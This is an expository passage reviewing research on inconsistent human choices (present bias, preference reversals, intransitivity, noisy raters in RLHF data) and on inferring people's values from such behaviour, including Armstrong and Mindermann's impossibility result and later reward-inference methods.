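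Experiments on sadness have tested the first prediction. Lerner, Li and Weber (2013), in *The Financial Costs of Sadness*, found that the median sad participant would accept 13 to 34 per cent less money than the median neutral participant to be paid immediately instead of in three months. If the neutral participant would accept 50 dollars today, the sad one would accept between 33 and 43.50 dollars. A further experiment showed that sadness increased present bias but not general impatience, which in the formula means a lower β and an unchanged δ. Disgust had no such effect, so not all unpleasant feelings make people favour immediate rewards.

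This fits the earlier finding that sad people sold their highlighter pens for less, which is what we would expect if sadness makes people want a change straight away. It also suggests that a person's β can vary from day to day, which would help explain why so few of Halevy's students gave the same answers a month apart. But the sadness was incidental to the choice, so while the experiment shows that a feeling can increase present bias, it does not show whether a feeling causes ordinary present bias.

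Brain scans once seemed to settle this question. In 2004, McClure and colleagues scanned people while they chose between smaller, earlier gift certificates and larger, later ones. Regions linked to emotion and reward, including the ventral striatum, were more active when one of the options was available that day. Parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay. McClure and colleagues proposed that an impulsive system responsible for β competes with a more deliberate one responsible for δ.

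A brain region that responds to value will also respond more to immediate rewards, because people usually value them more. In 2007 Kable and Glimcher scanned people who were choosing between $20 now and a larger sum later, and used each person's choices to estimate how much they valued the delayed sum. Activity in the ventral striatum and nearby reward regions tracked that value, even when the money was months away. Activity did not fall with delay more steeply than the person's own valuation, as it should have if these regions belonged to an impulsive system that responded mainly to immediate rewards.

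Kable and Glimcher's account is stronger because it also explains the earlier scans. It leaves a role for emotion, since feelings may help set the value that these regions respond to, but it undercuts the idea that one part of the brain makes the plan and a more emotional part breaks it.

Feelings can also keep people to their plans. Pfister and Böhm (2008) argue in *The multiplicity of emotions* that one function of emotion is to make people stick to decisions, especially moral and social ones. Someone who promised in March to help a friend move house may much prefer to stay in bed on the day, but still go because she would feel guilty if she didn't.

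## How inconsistent are human choices, and how much of it is noise?

Some of the students who departed from their plans in Halevy's experiment may never have had a firm answer and may have just named an amount that seemed about right that day. Attributing a reversal to hunger, anger or an approaching deadline requires knowing how much people's answers vary when nothing relevant has changed.

### A fixed ranking with random slips

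In 1951, Mosteller and Nogee repeatedly offered people the same gambles over several weeks. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes one series of these gambles, each with a one-in-three chance of losing 5 cents and a two-in-three chance of winning a prize of 5 to 16 cents. One participant always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16. For prizes in between, the same person sometimes accepted and sometimes refused, and accepted more often as the prize rose.

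The usual way to describe such behaviour is a *noisy choice rule*, in which people choose better options more often but not always. The most common version, also known as the logit or Boltzmann rule, is

P(A) = exp(λu_A) / (exp(λu_A) + exp(λu_B)),

where P(A) is the chance of choosing A over B, exp(x) is the number e raised to the power x, and λ measures how sensitive the person is to differences in utility. If λ is 0, she might as well toss a coin. As λ grows, she comes closer to an optimising system, which always takes the better option.

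If she answers the same question twice, and the slips are independent, the chance that her answers disagree is 2 × P(A) × (1 − P(A)). With λ = 1, this gives:

| Utility gap between A and B | Chance of choosing A | Chance that two answers disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |

Someone whose ranking never changes can still contradict herself on 39 per cent of repeated questions. We can't tell from her choices alone whether she is careless or has a weak preference, because the formula depends only on λ multiplied by the gap.

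Random slips can also make an orderly person look like the trader in the money pump. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and she chooses once from each pair. The chance that she picks A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6.4 per cent. The chance of the opposite circle is 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.88, which is also about 6.4 per cent. The two are equal whatever the utilities are, because the odds of the three choices in a circle multiply to

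exp(λ(u_A − u_B + u_B − u_C + u_C − u_A)) = exp(0) = 1.

Under this rule, about one person in eight would produce a circle in this example, and both directions would be equally common. A strong tendency to err in one direction needs another explanation.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found such a tendency in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with about the same expected value, one fairly safe and the other a long shot. For example, the safe bet might offer a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, while the long shot offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest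 price at which they would sell each bet.

In 42.5 per cent of cases, a student chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite reversal occurred in only 3.1 per cent. Every time they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot. The students were not indifferent when they chose, since 65 per cent never described a preference as "slight".

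Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether random errors could account for this. They assumed that students had the same probability p of truly preferring the safe bet in both tasks, but sometimes reported the opposite of their true preference, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. The results would then require p × (1 − p) to be 0.295, but this product can never exceed 0.25. It comes closest when p is one half, and both kinds of reversal should then be equally common, whatever the error rates.

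They also repeated the experiment with 14 men who played the bets for money. Each man made every choice and set every price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers. The percentages were 32.1 and 4.8. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, chose the safe bet all three times but finally priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. A dealer could sell him the long shot for 550, let him swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400, making 150 points a round. They interviewed 11 of the men and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing how this money pump worked. The other two insisted that their original answers were what they really felt.

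Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough. This inflates the price of a long shot much more than that of a safe bet. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the chances directly. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, a larger loss on the long shot made people more likely to choose the safe bet but did not affect the prices they offered. A larger prize on the long shot raised its price but did not make people more likely to choose it.

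The economists Grether and Plott suspected that preference reversals would disappear under proper incentives. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they describe their experiments as an attempt "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", but the reversals persisted. Lichtenstein and Slovic had also found them among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, as they report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. According to Collins and James (2015), however, Cox and Grether made reversals less common in 1996.

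A subtler kind of noise might still explain the pattern. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine 100 people who, on average, value a long shot, a safe bet and a certain sum equally, but whose feelings about the long shot vary more. Now raise the certain sum a little. They still choose the long shot over the cash 27 per cent of the time, but the safe bet over the cash only 7 per cent of the time. If they choose between the two bets at random, the chance of picking the long shot over the cash, the cash over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot is

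0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5 = 0.126.

The chance of the opposite circle is 0.73 × 0.07 × 0.5, or 0.026. A researcher would see about 13 people choose in a circle in one direction and three in the other, although none of them has a circular ranking. The simple rule can't produce this imbalance because it treats all options as equally variable.

To separate this possibility from a true difference between choosing and pricing, Loomes and Pogrebna measured values in both ways with 184 people. The safe bet had an 80 per cent chance of paying £12, and the long shot a 25 per cent chance of paying £50. Participants chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose repeatedly between each bet and various certain sums, which allowed the researchers to infer what each bet was worth to them, and on four separate occasions they stated a value for each bet directly. This is how many people had values that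 contradicted most of their choices between the bets:

| Source of the values | Chose the safe bet, valued the long shot more | Chose the long shot, valued the safe bet more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inferred from repeated choices | 12 | 1 |
| Stated directly | 117 | 1 |

Noise may explain much of the small effect in the top row, but it can hardly explain the effect in the bottom row. Eighty-five people typically valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, yet chose the safe bet all eight times. The average value of the long shot was £18.32 when people stated it and £6.55 when it was inferred from their choices.

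The stated values were far from random, since people who put a high value on one long shot also tended to put a high value on another (the rank correlation was 0.915). But a person's stated value for a long shot was only weakly correlated with the value inferred from her choices (0.165). People seem to have one fairly orderly way of choosing and another of pricing. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which reveals the true preference. Asking the same question more often would make each answer more precise but would not remove the difference between them.

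### Does anyone really prefer in circles?

The best-known evidence for circular preferences is Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment with five gambles, which ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4. Neighbouring gambles differed by only 1/24 in probability and 25 cents in prize money. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in probability and take the larger prize. But the difference in probability between the first and last gambles is hard to ignore, so the same people might choose the last one for its better odds, which would make their preferences circular.

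Each participant saw every pair 20 times, and Tversky counted the option chosen more than half the time as the preferred one. Such preferences are orderly if they satisfy *weak stochastic transitivity*, which requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. The noisy choice rule always satisfies this condition because people following it choose the option with the higher utility most of the time. Several participants seemed to violate it, but Tversky had selected them because they showed signs of doing so in an earlier test.

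Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, use a story about a student and his adviser to show what is wrong with this test. They meet three times a week, at the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). Each time, the student offers the adviser two of the three places. Over many meetings, she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A two-thirds of the time. The student begins to doubt her rationality, but she always chooses the place nearest to where she has just been teaching:

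| Day | Her ranking by distance |
| --- | --- |
| Monday | A, then B, then C |
| Wednesday | B, then C, then A |
| Friday | C, then A, then B |

Changing feelings could make a person's choices go in a circle overall, even if her ranking in each state is transitive. Suppose someone prefers supper, then a run, then a film when hungry; the run, then the film, then supper when restless; and the film, then supper, then the run when tired. If she is in each state equally often, she will choose supper over the run, the run over the film, and the film over supper, each two-thirds of the time. A single fixed ranking with random slips could not produce these proportions.

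Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test, the *triangle inequality*:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

A second adviser in the story chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time. He looks more sensible than the first and passes Tversky's test. But he must hold the first two preferences together on at least 80 per cent of occasions, so if his ranking is transitive every time, he must choose A over C at least that often. This means that the first two proportions minus the third can be at most 1. His come to 1.1, so he fails, while the first adviser's come to exactly 1.

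When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, violations were about as common as their statistical test would produce by chance. *Risky decision making* also reports that later studies failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, however, review six replications in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* and find that many individuals predictably violated weak stochastic transitivity. But the first adviser violates it too, so their finding does not show that anyone's preferences were circular at a single moment. The manuscript of the review, *Intransitive and Transitive Preferences*, adds that Tversky limited changes in preference by working within a fairly short period and controlling the context. This makes changes of mood a less likely explanation, though people's attention could still have shifted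 between prizes and probabilities from one question to the next.

The triangle inequality can also miss circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and the reverse the rest of the time. She chooses each option in each pair 50 per cent of the time and passes the test, although her preferences are never transitive. Birnbaum (2011) also notes in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that Regenwetter and colleagues assume a person draws a ranking at random for each choice. Moods usually last longer than a single choice. The evidence gives little reason to think that circular preferences are common, though it doesn't prove that people are always transitive. It is much clearer that people's rankings change.

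### Decoys and budgets

Adding an option can also reveal inconsistency. Suppose a shop sells a cheap camera rated 50 for quality and an expensive one rated 70, then adds a third at the higher price that is rated only 65. Nobody has a reason to buy this *decoy*, but in 1982 Huber, Payne and Puto found that adding one could increase sales of the similar but better option. This *attraction effect* conflicts with the noisy choice rule. Under that rule, a third option adds a term to the bottom of the fraction, which slightly lowers the shares of the other two and leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

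The attraction effect became a standard example of irrational choice, but it may depend on how researchers present the options. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Frederick, Lee and Baskin found it mainly when people compared numbers, such as a price and a quality score. It usually disappeared when people could see or experience the difference. In the same year, Yang and Lynn reported that only 11 of their 91 attempts had produced a reliable effect. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect requires people to notice that the decoy is worse and to have no strong existing preference between the other options. These conditions are sensible, but they make the effect much less useful for predicting what people do in shops, where few products come with a quality score and many customers already know what they like.

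Choi, Kariv and colleagues used a more general test in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014). They asked 1,182 Dutch adults to divide a budget between two accounts 25 times, with different prices each time. Each account had an equal chance of being the one that paid out. A person might choose division A when she could have afforded B, and later choose B when she could have afforded A with money to spare. If she always prefers having more, no single ranking of the divisions can explain both choices.

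Suppose she has 100 tokens both times. These are invented choices:

| | Price of a unit in the first account | Price of a unit in the second account | Units she buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | 1 | 2 | 20 and 40 |
| Second choice | 2 | 1 | 40 and 20 |

At the first set of prices, 40 and 20 units would have cost her 80 tokens, and 20 and 40 units would have cost the same at the second. Each time, she passed up the division she chose on the other occasion, although it would have left her with 20 tokens. Economists measure this inconsistency with an efficiency index, the largest share of her budget at which the contradiction disappears. She scores 0.8, and a perfectly consistent person would score 1.

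The Dutch participants' average score was about 0.88, which means their budgets would have to shrink by about 12 per cent to remove the contradictions. People with scores one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after allowing for factors such as income and education. This does not establish that consistency makes people rich, and a high score does not mean that someone chooses well, since a person who always put everything in the first account would score a perfect 1. The score measures the size of the contradictions, but it can't show whether they come from slips, changes of mood or a fixed habit of attending to the wrong thing.

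### Preferences made on the spot

The noisy choice rule assumes that a person has a ranking and sometimes fails to act on it. Slovic and other psychologists argue that people often have no ranking until somebody asks. They then put together a *constructed preference* from the considerations that come to mind, which depend partly on the question. Asking people to price a bet draws their attention to the prize, while asking them to choose between two bets draws it to the odds. People may also respond differently to a treatment when its 90 per cent survival rate is described as a 10 per cent death rate.

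A constructed preference can still be informative. Someone torn between two jobs may give different answers on Monday and Tuesday because she thinks of the salary one day and the commute the next, and she cares about both. If she would choose the first job in three-quarters of the situations in which she might be asked, that is reasonable evidence of a weak preference for it. In the noisy choice rule, that choice rate corresponds to λ × (u_A − u_B) = 1.1.

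But some answers may express no preference at all. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions bore little relation to their earlier answers. Many people seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call these answers *non-attitudes*. Unlike a weak preference, a non-attitude remains a coin toss however many times one asks.

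### Raters who disagree with themselves

Answers like these matter in practice when developers use them to train AI systems. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a language model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of people's ratings may not reflect stable preferences.

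One study used two datasets to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, they rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings differed by at least 15 points in 19.9 per cent of the 683 similar pairs in PRISM and 35.7 per cent of the 673 in PluriHarms. For the median PRISM rater, 56.4 per cent of their own pairs differed by that much. Since this is higher than the overall PRISM figure, people with many pairs must have been more consistent.

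These percentages show that individual ratings are imprecise, but they aren't evidence of anything more than ordinary noise. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores. If the shifts followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 32 per cent of them would be at least that large.

Another problem with the PluriHarms figure is that all 673 comparisons come from just seven pairs of prompts, rated by 100 people. In four of those pairs, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other, so a gap of 15 points may be reasonable. The other three pairs, which they judged equivalent in meaning, provide a fairer test. Ratings differed by 16 to 30 points in 12.5 per cent of the 281 comparisons from these pairs, and by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent. One person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding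 a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

In PRISM, some people had rated exactly the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these cases in which the ratings differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them by likely cause:

| Category | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
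| Non-attitude | 25 | A chatbot's reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 | A response that merely repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A response agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

It is hard to see why the rater's view of the greeting would have changed. But PRISM asked people to rate responses from several models side by side at the start of a conversation, so the score may have depended partly on the other responses on the screen. And because the researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, the table does not show how often people rate identical items inconsistently. The researchers classed 57 per cent of these cases as non-attitudes, but that percentage can't be applied to ratings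 in general. They also used an item's content to help decide its category, so it is unsurprising that every inconsistent rating of a greeting or similar pleasantry was classed as a non-attitude.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency doesn't average out over many raters, because the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

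Part of this link may come from the scale itself. A severe rater who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 will rarely give two ratings 15 points apart, so she will look consistent even if she pays little attention. Filtering out inconsistent people would then favour severe raters over moderate ones, whether or not their judgements were better. Removing people at random would also change some verdicts, especially close ones. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering produces a better reward model, which they describe as an open question.

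They found no easy way to identify unreliable raters in advance, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the variation. They argue that inattention does not explain the inconsistencies, which persisted among people who passed attention checks. They also argue that a more elaborate model of noise would not solve the problem, because a missing preference, a preference that depends on wording and a misread question call for different remedies. Distinguishing these cases is useful, but their results do not show that it can be done reliably from ratings alone. Asking the same people to rate the same items several times, with the wording and order varied, would be a better test than searching old datasets for accidental repeats.

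### Does emotion make people less consistent?

In five experiments reported in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2009), Lee, Amir and Ariely asked people to choose between pairs of products under conditions designed to encourage more or less reliance on emotional reactions. People who relied more on their emotions made fewer circular choices. Combining the experiments, they also found that choices were more consistent for products that aroused stronger feelings. These results are evidence against the idea that passing feelings cause most inconsistency.

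Regenwetter and colleagues list this study among those that measure inconsistency by counting circles, a method they consider unreliable. Suppose someone's choices among ten products fit a single ranking except for one slip. Picking the third-best product over the best creates one circle, while picking the worst over the best creates eight. Because the count depends on which slips people make as well as how many, there is good reason not to treat it as a measure of how irrational someone is. This is less of a problem for comparing conditions, unless emotion mainly changes which slips people make.

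The noisy choice rule could explain the result without assuming that emotion makes people better at comparing options. People may have clearer preferences among products that arouse strong feelings, so the differences in utility would be larger and people would make fewer mistakes. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that feelings mostly disrupt an otherwise orderly ranking.

In two studies, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region implicated in Elliot's difficulties, made less consistent choices. Fellows and Farah (2007) compared 21 people with frontal lobe damage and 19 healthy people on simple, risk-free choices. Those with ventromedial damage had less consistent preferences than the healthy group, while those whose damage had spared that region performed normally. Camille and colleagues (2011) used a budget test in which people chose between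 combinations of chocolate bars and juice. Patients with ventromedial damage were more likely to make choices that no single ranking could explain.

These patients didn't have to assess gambles or learn about hidden penalties, so some of the objections to the Iowa gambling task don't apply. The results suggest that the region helps people compare the value of options even in easy decisions. But as in Elliot's case, the loss of feeling may not be the cause.

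Emotion may thus make choices more consistent at one moment and less consistent over time. But some feelings may make choices less consistent even at a single moment, since Fiedler found that good moods increased intransitive choice. An office worker like those in Read and van Leeuwen's study might always choose chocolate when hungry and fruit after lunch, yet look perfectly consistent to a researcher who only asked after lunch.

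## Can a system work out what people want from inconsistent choices?

Suppose a system does the shopping for an office worker who always chooses chocolate when hungry and fruit after lunch. Even with a complete record of her choices, the system could not tell whether she wants different snacks at different times, or wants fruit all along and gives in when she is hungry. *Reward inference* means using a person's behaviour or feedback to work out what they value. The best-known method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, looks for a numerical reward that would explain the person's behaviour.

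Values do not produce behaviour on their own, however. Something has to turn them into actions, and researchers call it the *planner*. It includes a person's skill at getting what she wants, along with her biases and limits. In symbols,

π = p(R),

where R is her values, written as a number for each action in each situation, p is her planner, and π is what she would do in every situation. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. That is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are.

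### One late night, four explanations

At dinner, a woman says she wants to go to sleep at eleven. At eleven she is scrolling on her phone, and she carries on until one.

Present bias can explain this. Suppose an hour of scrolling is worth 6 to her until one o'clock and 4 after that, because she is tired, and each hour of lost sleep makes the next day worse by 8. She multiplies anything in the future by her β of 0.7. At dinner both the scrolling and the lost sleep are in the future, so she compares 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 with 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 and plans to sleep. At eleven the scrolling is immediate, so she compares 6 with 5.6 and scrolls. She does the same at midnight. At one o'clock she compares 4 with 5.6 and puts the phone down.

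Other explanations fit just as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe three that can fit any behaviour at all. Applied to this woman, and set beside present bias, they look like this:

| Planner | What she values | How the planner works | What would help her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | Exactly what she does: 1 for each action she takes, 0 for any other | Picks the most valuable action | Keep the phone charged and the videos coming |
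| Indifferent | Nothing | Produces the same evening whatever she values | Nothing is better or worse for her |
| Contrary | The opposite of what she does | Picks the least valuable action | Take the phone away at eleven, and keep her awake at one |
| Present-biased | Sleep more than late scrolling | Gives extra weight to the present | Offer at dinner to lock the phone at eleven |

All four accounts predict the same behavior that evening, including her remark at dinner. If she is a perfect planner, saying that she wants to sleep is another thing she values doing, perhaps because it sounds responsible. A system can treat the remark as evidence that she values sleep only if it already assumes that people report their wants accurately, which is a claim about the planner.

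The contrary and present-biased accounts even lead to the same recommendation at eleven. They differ at one o'clock, when the contrary account implies that going to bed is what she wants least. It also implies that she hates drinking when she is thirsty and seeing the friends she chooses to see.

### Why watching her for longer does not help

Some ambiguity in reward inference is harmless. Adding 5 to all of someone's values, or doubling them, doesn't change how she ranks her options. Another kind disappears if the observer can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different situations. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation can't determine her values from that alone. This is because, for any behaviour and any set of values, some planner (a rule for turning values into behaviour) produces that behaviour from those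 values.

The one-line proof is to let the planner produce π whatever values it receives. This is the indifferent planner in the table, which is compatible with any values, from a love of sleep to a hatred of it. Armstrong and Mindermann see the result as an instance of Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption.

They also use a result by Everitt and colleagues on how much loss this ignorance can cause. Whatever a helper does, some set of values makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible. Suppose the helper must either lock the phone or leave it alone, and each option may be worth anything from −1 to 1. The largest possible loss is 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no amount of watching the person lets the helper guarantee a smaller one.

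### Simpler explanations are not more sensible ones

Scientists face the same kind of problem whenever many theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann claim that this principle does not rule out the contrary planner, even though the planner looks contrived.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it down. Suppose the shortest description of everything the woman would do takes a million bits. Any planner and values that fit her must together take nearly that many, because a short program can work out her behaviour by applying the planner to the values. The indifferent planner takes only the million bits plus a short instruction to ignore her values, so it is about as simple as any explanation can be. The perfect planner is nearly as short, since its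 values are just "1 for whatever she does", and the contrary planner adds only a couple of minus signs.

The minus signs also make it hard to single out sensible explanations. The present-biased woman who values sleep would behave identically if all her values were reversed and her planner reversed them back before using them. This second description is only a few bits longer, but in it she hates being rested. If a system chose between the two descriptions by length, its choice would rest on a tiny difference that depends on how it happened to write them down.

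They prove outright that any values can fit any behaviour and that the three constructions in the table always fit. Their results about simplicity are also proved, but hold only for a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as applying a planner to values or reversing a sign. The condition is needed because the length of an explanation depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0 and all the others are enormously long. There is no settled definition of a reasonable language, although it would be odd if one needed a long program to reverse a sign.

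Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is considerably *more* complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a full account of someone's biases would need a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that thousands of years of thought have produced no simple method for inferring values from behaviour.

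The conjecture could well be false. Perhaps the shortest description of the woman's behaviour is that she has certain wants and certain biases, just as the shortest description of the planets' movements refers to gravity. The sensible explanation would then be among the simplest. But the indifferent planner could contain the same description as a way of generating her behaviour, which would make it equally simple, and so could the mirror image. Choosing the simplest explanation would not favour the absurd ones, but it still wouldn't rule them out.

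Other measures of simplicity do not seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the problem remains even if a program's running time is counted as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the values to be equally complex would exclude the three constructions in the table, but similar ones could split the complexity between the two in any proportion required.

### Naming the bias in advance

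If behaviour and simplicity are not enough, a system needs an assumption about the planner or the values. The usual one is the noisy choice rule, which treats every departure from the best action as a random slip. This rule can mislead when the departures are all in the same direction. Suppose a system is deciding whether the woman prefers sleep by 2 units or scrolling by 2 units, with λ = 1 and even starting odds. Each night she scrolls multiplies the odds that she prefers scrolling by exp(2), or about 7.4. After ten such nights the odds are about 485 million to 1, even though she may in fact prefer sleep.

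*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) instead allows for particular mistakes. Its program models many possible people, who differ in what they want, what they believe, how steeply they discount the future, and whether they foresee their own temptations. It then calculates which of them would most likely have acted as the observed person did.

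They tested it on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A naive diner takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. A sophisticated diner with the same tastes takes a longer route to avoid passing it. The detour is informative because someone who liked doughnuts best would have no reason to make it. Similarly, a system might learn more from the one night the woman leaves her phone in the kitchen than from several nights when she scrolls.

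In one test, a diner went to the doughnut shop twice and once took the long route to the café. Under a model that did not allow for changes of mind over time, these choices implied that she preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program put the chance that she preferred the café at 59 per cent. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 27 (54 per cent) also thought she preferred the café, but a split that close could easily be chance. The agreement also can't show whether the program or the people were right, because the diner was invented and the researchers used human judgement as their standard.

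In another experiment, participants saw a single trip and knew nothing else about the diner. They favored a false belief or a simple preference over temptation as the explanation. A diner who walks past one doughnut shop and enters another may not know that the nearer one is open, or may like the second one better. The program ranked these explanations much as the participants did. Reporting several possible explanations is an advantage over always returning one, but the need to do so also shows that a few choices reveal little about their cause, even when the list of possible biases is short.

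### Learning the planner from examples

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so one appealing option is to let a program discover them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, then searched for the values that would make the network act as the person had.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that a system can't work out what people want from inconsistent choices without assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and then tried two further assumptions separately. In one version, they assumed that the system already had the person's values for some of the tasks. In the other, they assumed that the person's planning was close to perfect, so they started with a network that imitated a perfect planner and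 then adjusted it through training.

The people were simulated. There were six kinds, including a perfect planner, naive and sophisticated discounters, and someone overconfident about where her moves would take her, and each kind also came in a noisy version. They moved around grids on which seven squares had positive or negative values. The researchers then planned perfectly for the values the system had inferred, and counted how much of the best possible reward this earned by the person's true values:

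| What the system did | Average share of the best possible reward |
| --- | --- |
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed the noisy choice rule | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known values | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and values together from scratch | 2.6% |

The bottom row comes close to demonstrating the theorem. Without a starting point, the network found a combination of planner and values that fitted the behaviour, but the values were practically worthless. This version was still the best at prediction. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the values the same, it correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started from perfect planning. So predicting what someone will do doesn't prove that a system has worked out what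 they want.

Shah and colleagues were disappointed overall, concluding that their neural network lost more through inaccuracy than it gained by learning biases. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, the values inferred with an exact planning method earned 98.1 per cent of the possible reward, compared with 86.9 per cent for the network trained on known values. But the exact method fits a perfect planner best. Its average across all twelve simulated people was 71.9 per cent, because it failed badly with some of the noisy ones. Their figures suggest that learning the planner was the better choice for a system that does not know whom it is dealing with.

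### How noisy, how forgetful, how fast

A less ambitious approach is to keep the noisy choice rule but measure how noisy people are, which may depend on the task. Someone who steers a robot badly might have no trouble saying which of two routes is better. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated λ separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They gave each person a known goal and measured how often she fell short of it.

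They found that it is safer to set λ too low than too high. Suppose a woman prefers A to B by one unit and her true λ is 1, so she picks B 27 per cent of the time. If a system uses the correct λ, one choice of B counts as evidence of 2.7 to 1 that she prefers B. If it uses a λ of 5, the same choice counts as evidence of 148 to 1, and a system that started at even odds now gives a 99 per cent probability that she prefers B. Setting λ too low makes a system slow to draw conclusions, but more data can correct that.

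Estimating λ also improved inference for some simulated people whose mistakes were not random, including those who looked only a short way ahead and those who cared mostly about the best moment of an experience. It didn't help with simulated people who were too optimistic or pessimistic, whose choices looked noisier for some goals than for others. Seven real people then gave demonstrations, using deliberately awkward controls, and made comparisons. Estimating λ helped with the demonstrations but made little difference to the comparisons, which people got nearly right anyway.

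This method depends on people adopting the goal they are given. An experimenter can ask someone to steer towards the red squares, but can't ask the woman with the phone to value sleep at exactly 8 for an evening. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of calibration may be difficult outside such simple tasks.

Some apparent inconsistency comes from forgetting. A man who goes back to the kitchen three times may seem to enjoy the walk when he has forgotten whether he turned off the oven. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model such a person as acting sensibly with a memory that decays. Their simulated agent has to look at an object in one room, then walk to the end of a corridor and turn towards a matching object. With perfect memory, it looks once and goes. With a 40 per cent chance of losing each memory at every step, it looks for longer, and at 70 per cent it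 goes back to check. With no memory at all, it guesses, which saves time.

The program inferred the rate of forgetting from these patterns, and its average error fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps. A simulated assistant could then adjust its help, leaving people with good memories alone, reminding moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and telling the most forgetful which way to turn. But Zhu and colleagues gave the program the agent's goal and the workings of the maze. It had to infer only part of the planner, so their success does not show that a program could infer the planner and the values at once.

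People's choices also don't show how strongly they feel, but the time they take to choose might. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) study reward models that adapt to a new person from a few of that person's comparisons, without further training. They prove that a simple one-layer network will get some people's preferences wrong however many comparisons it is given.

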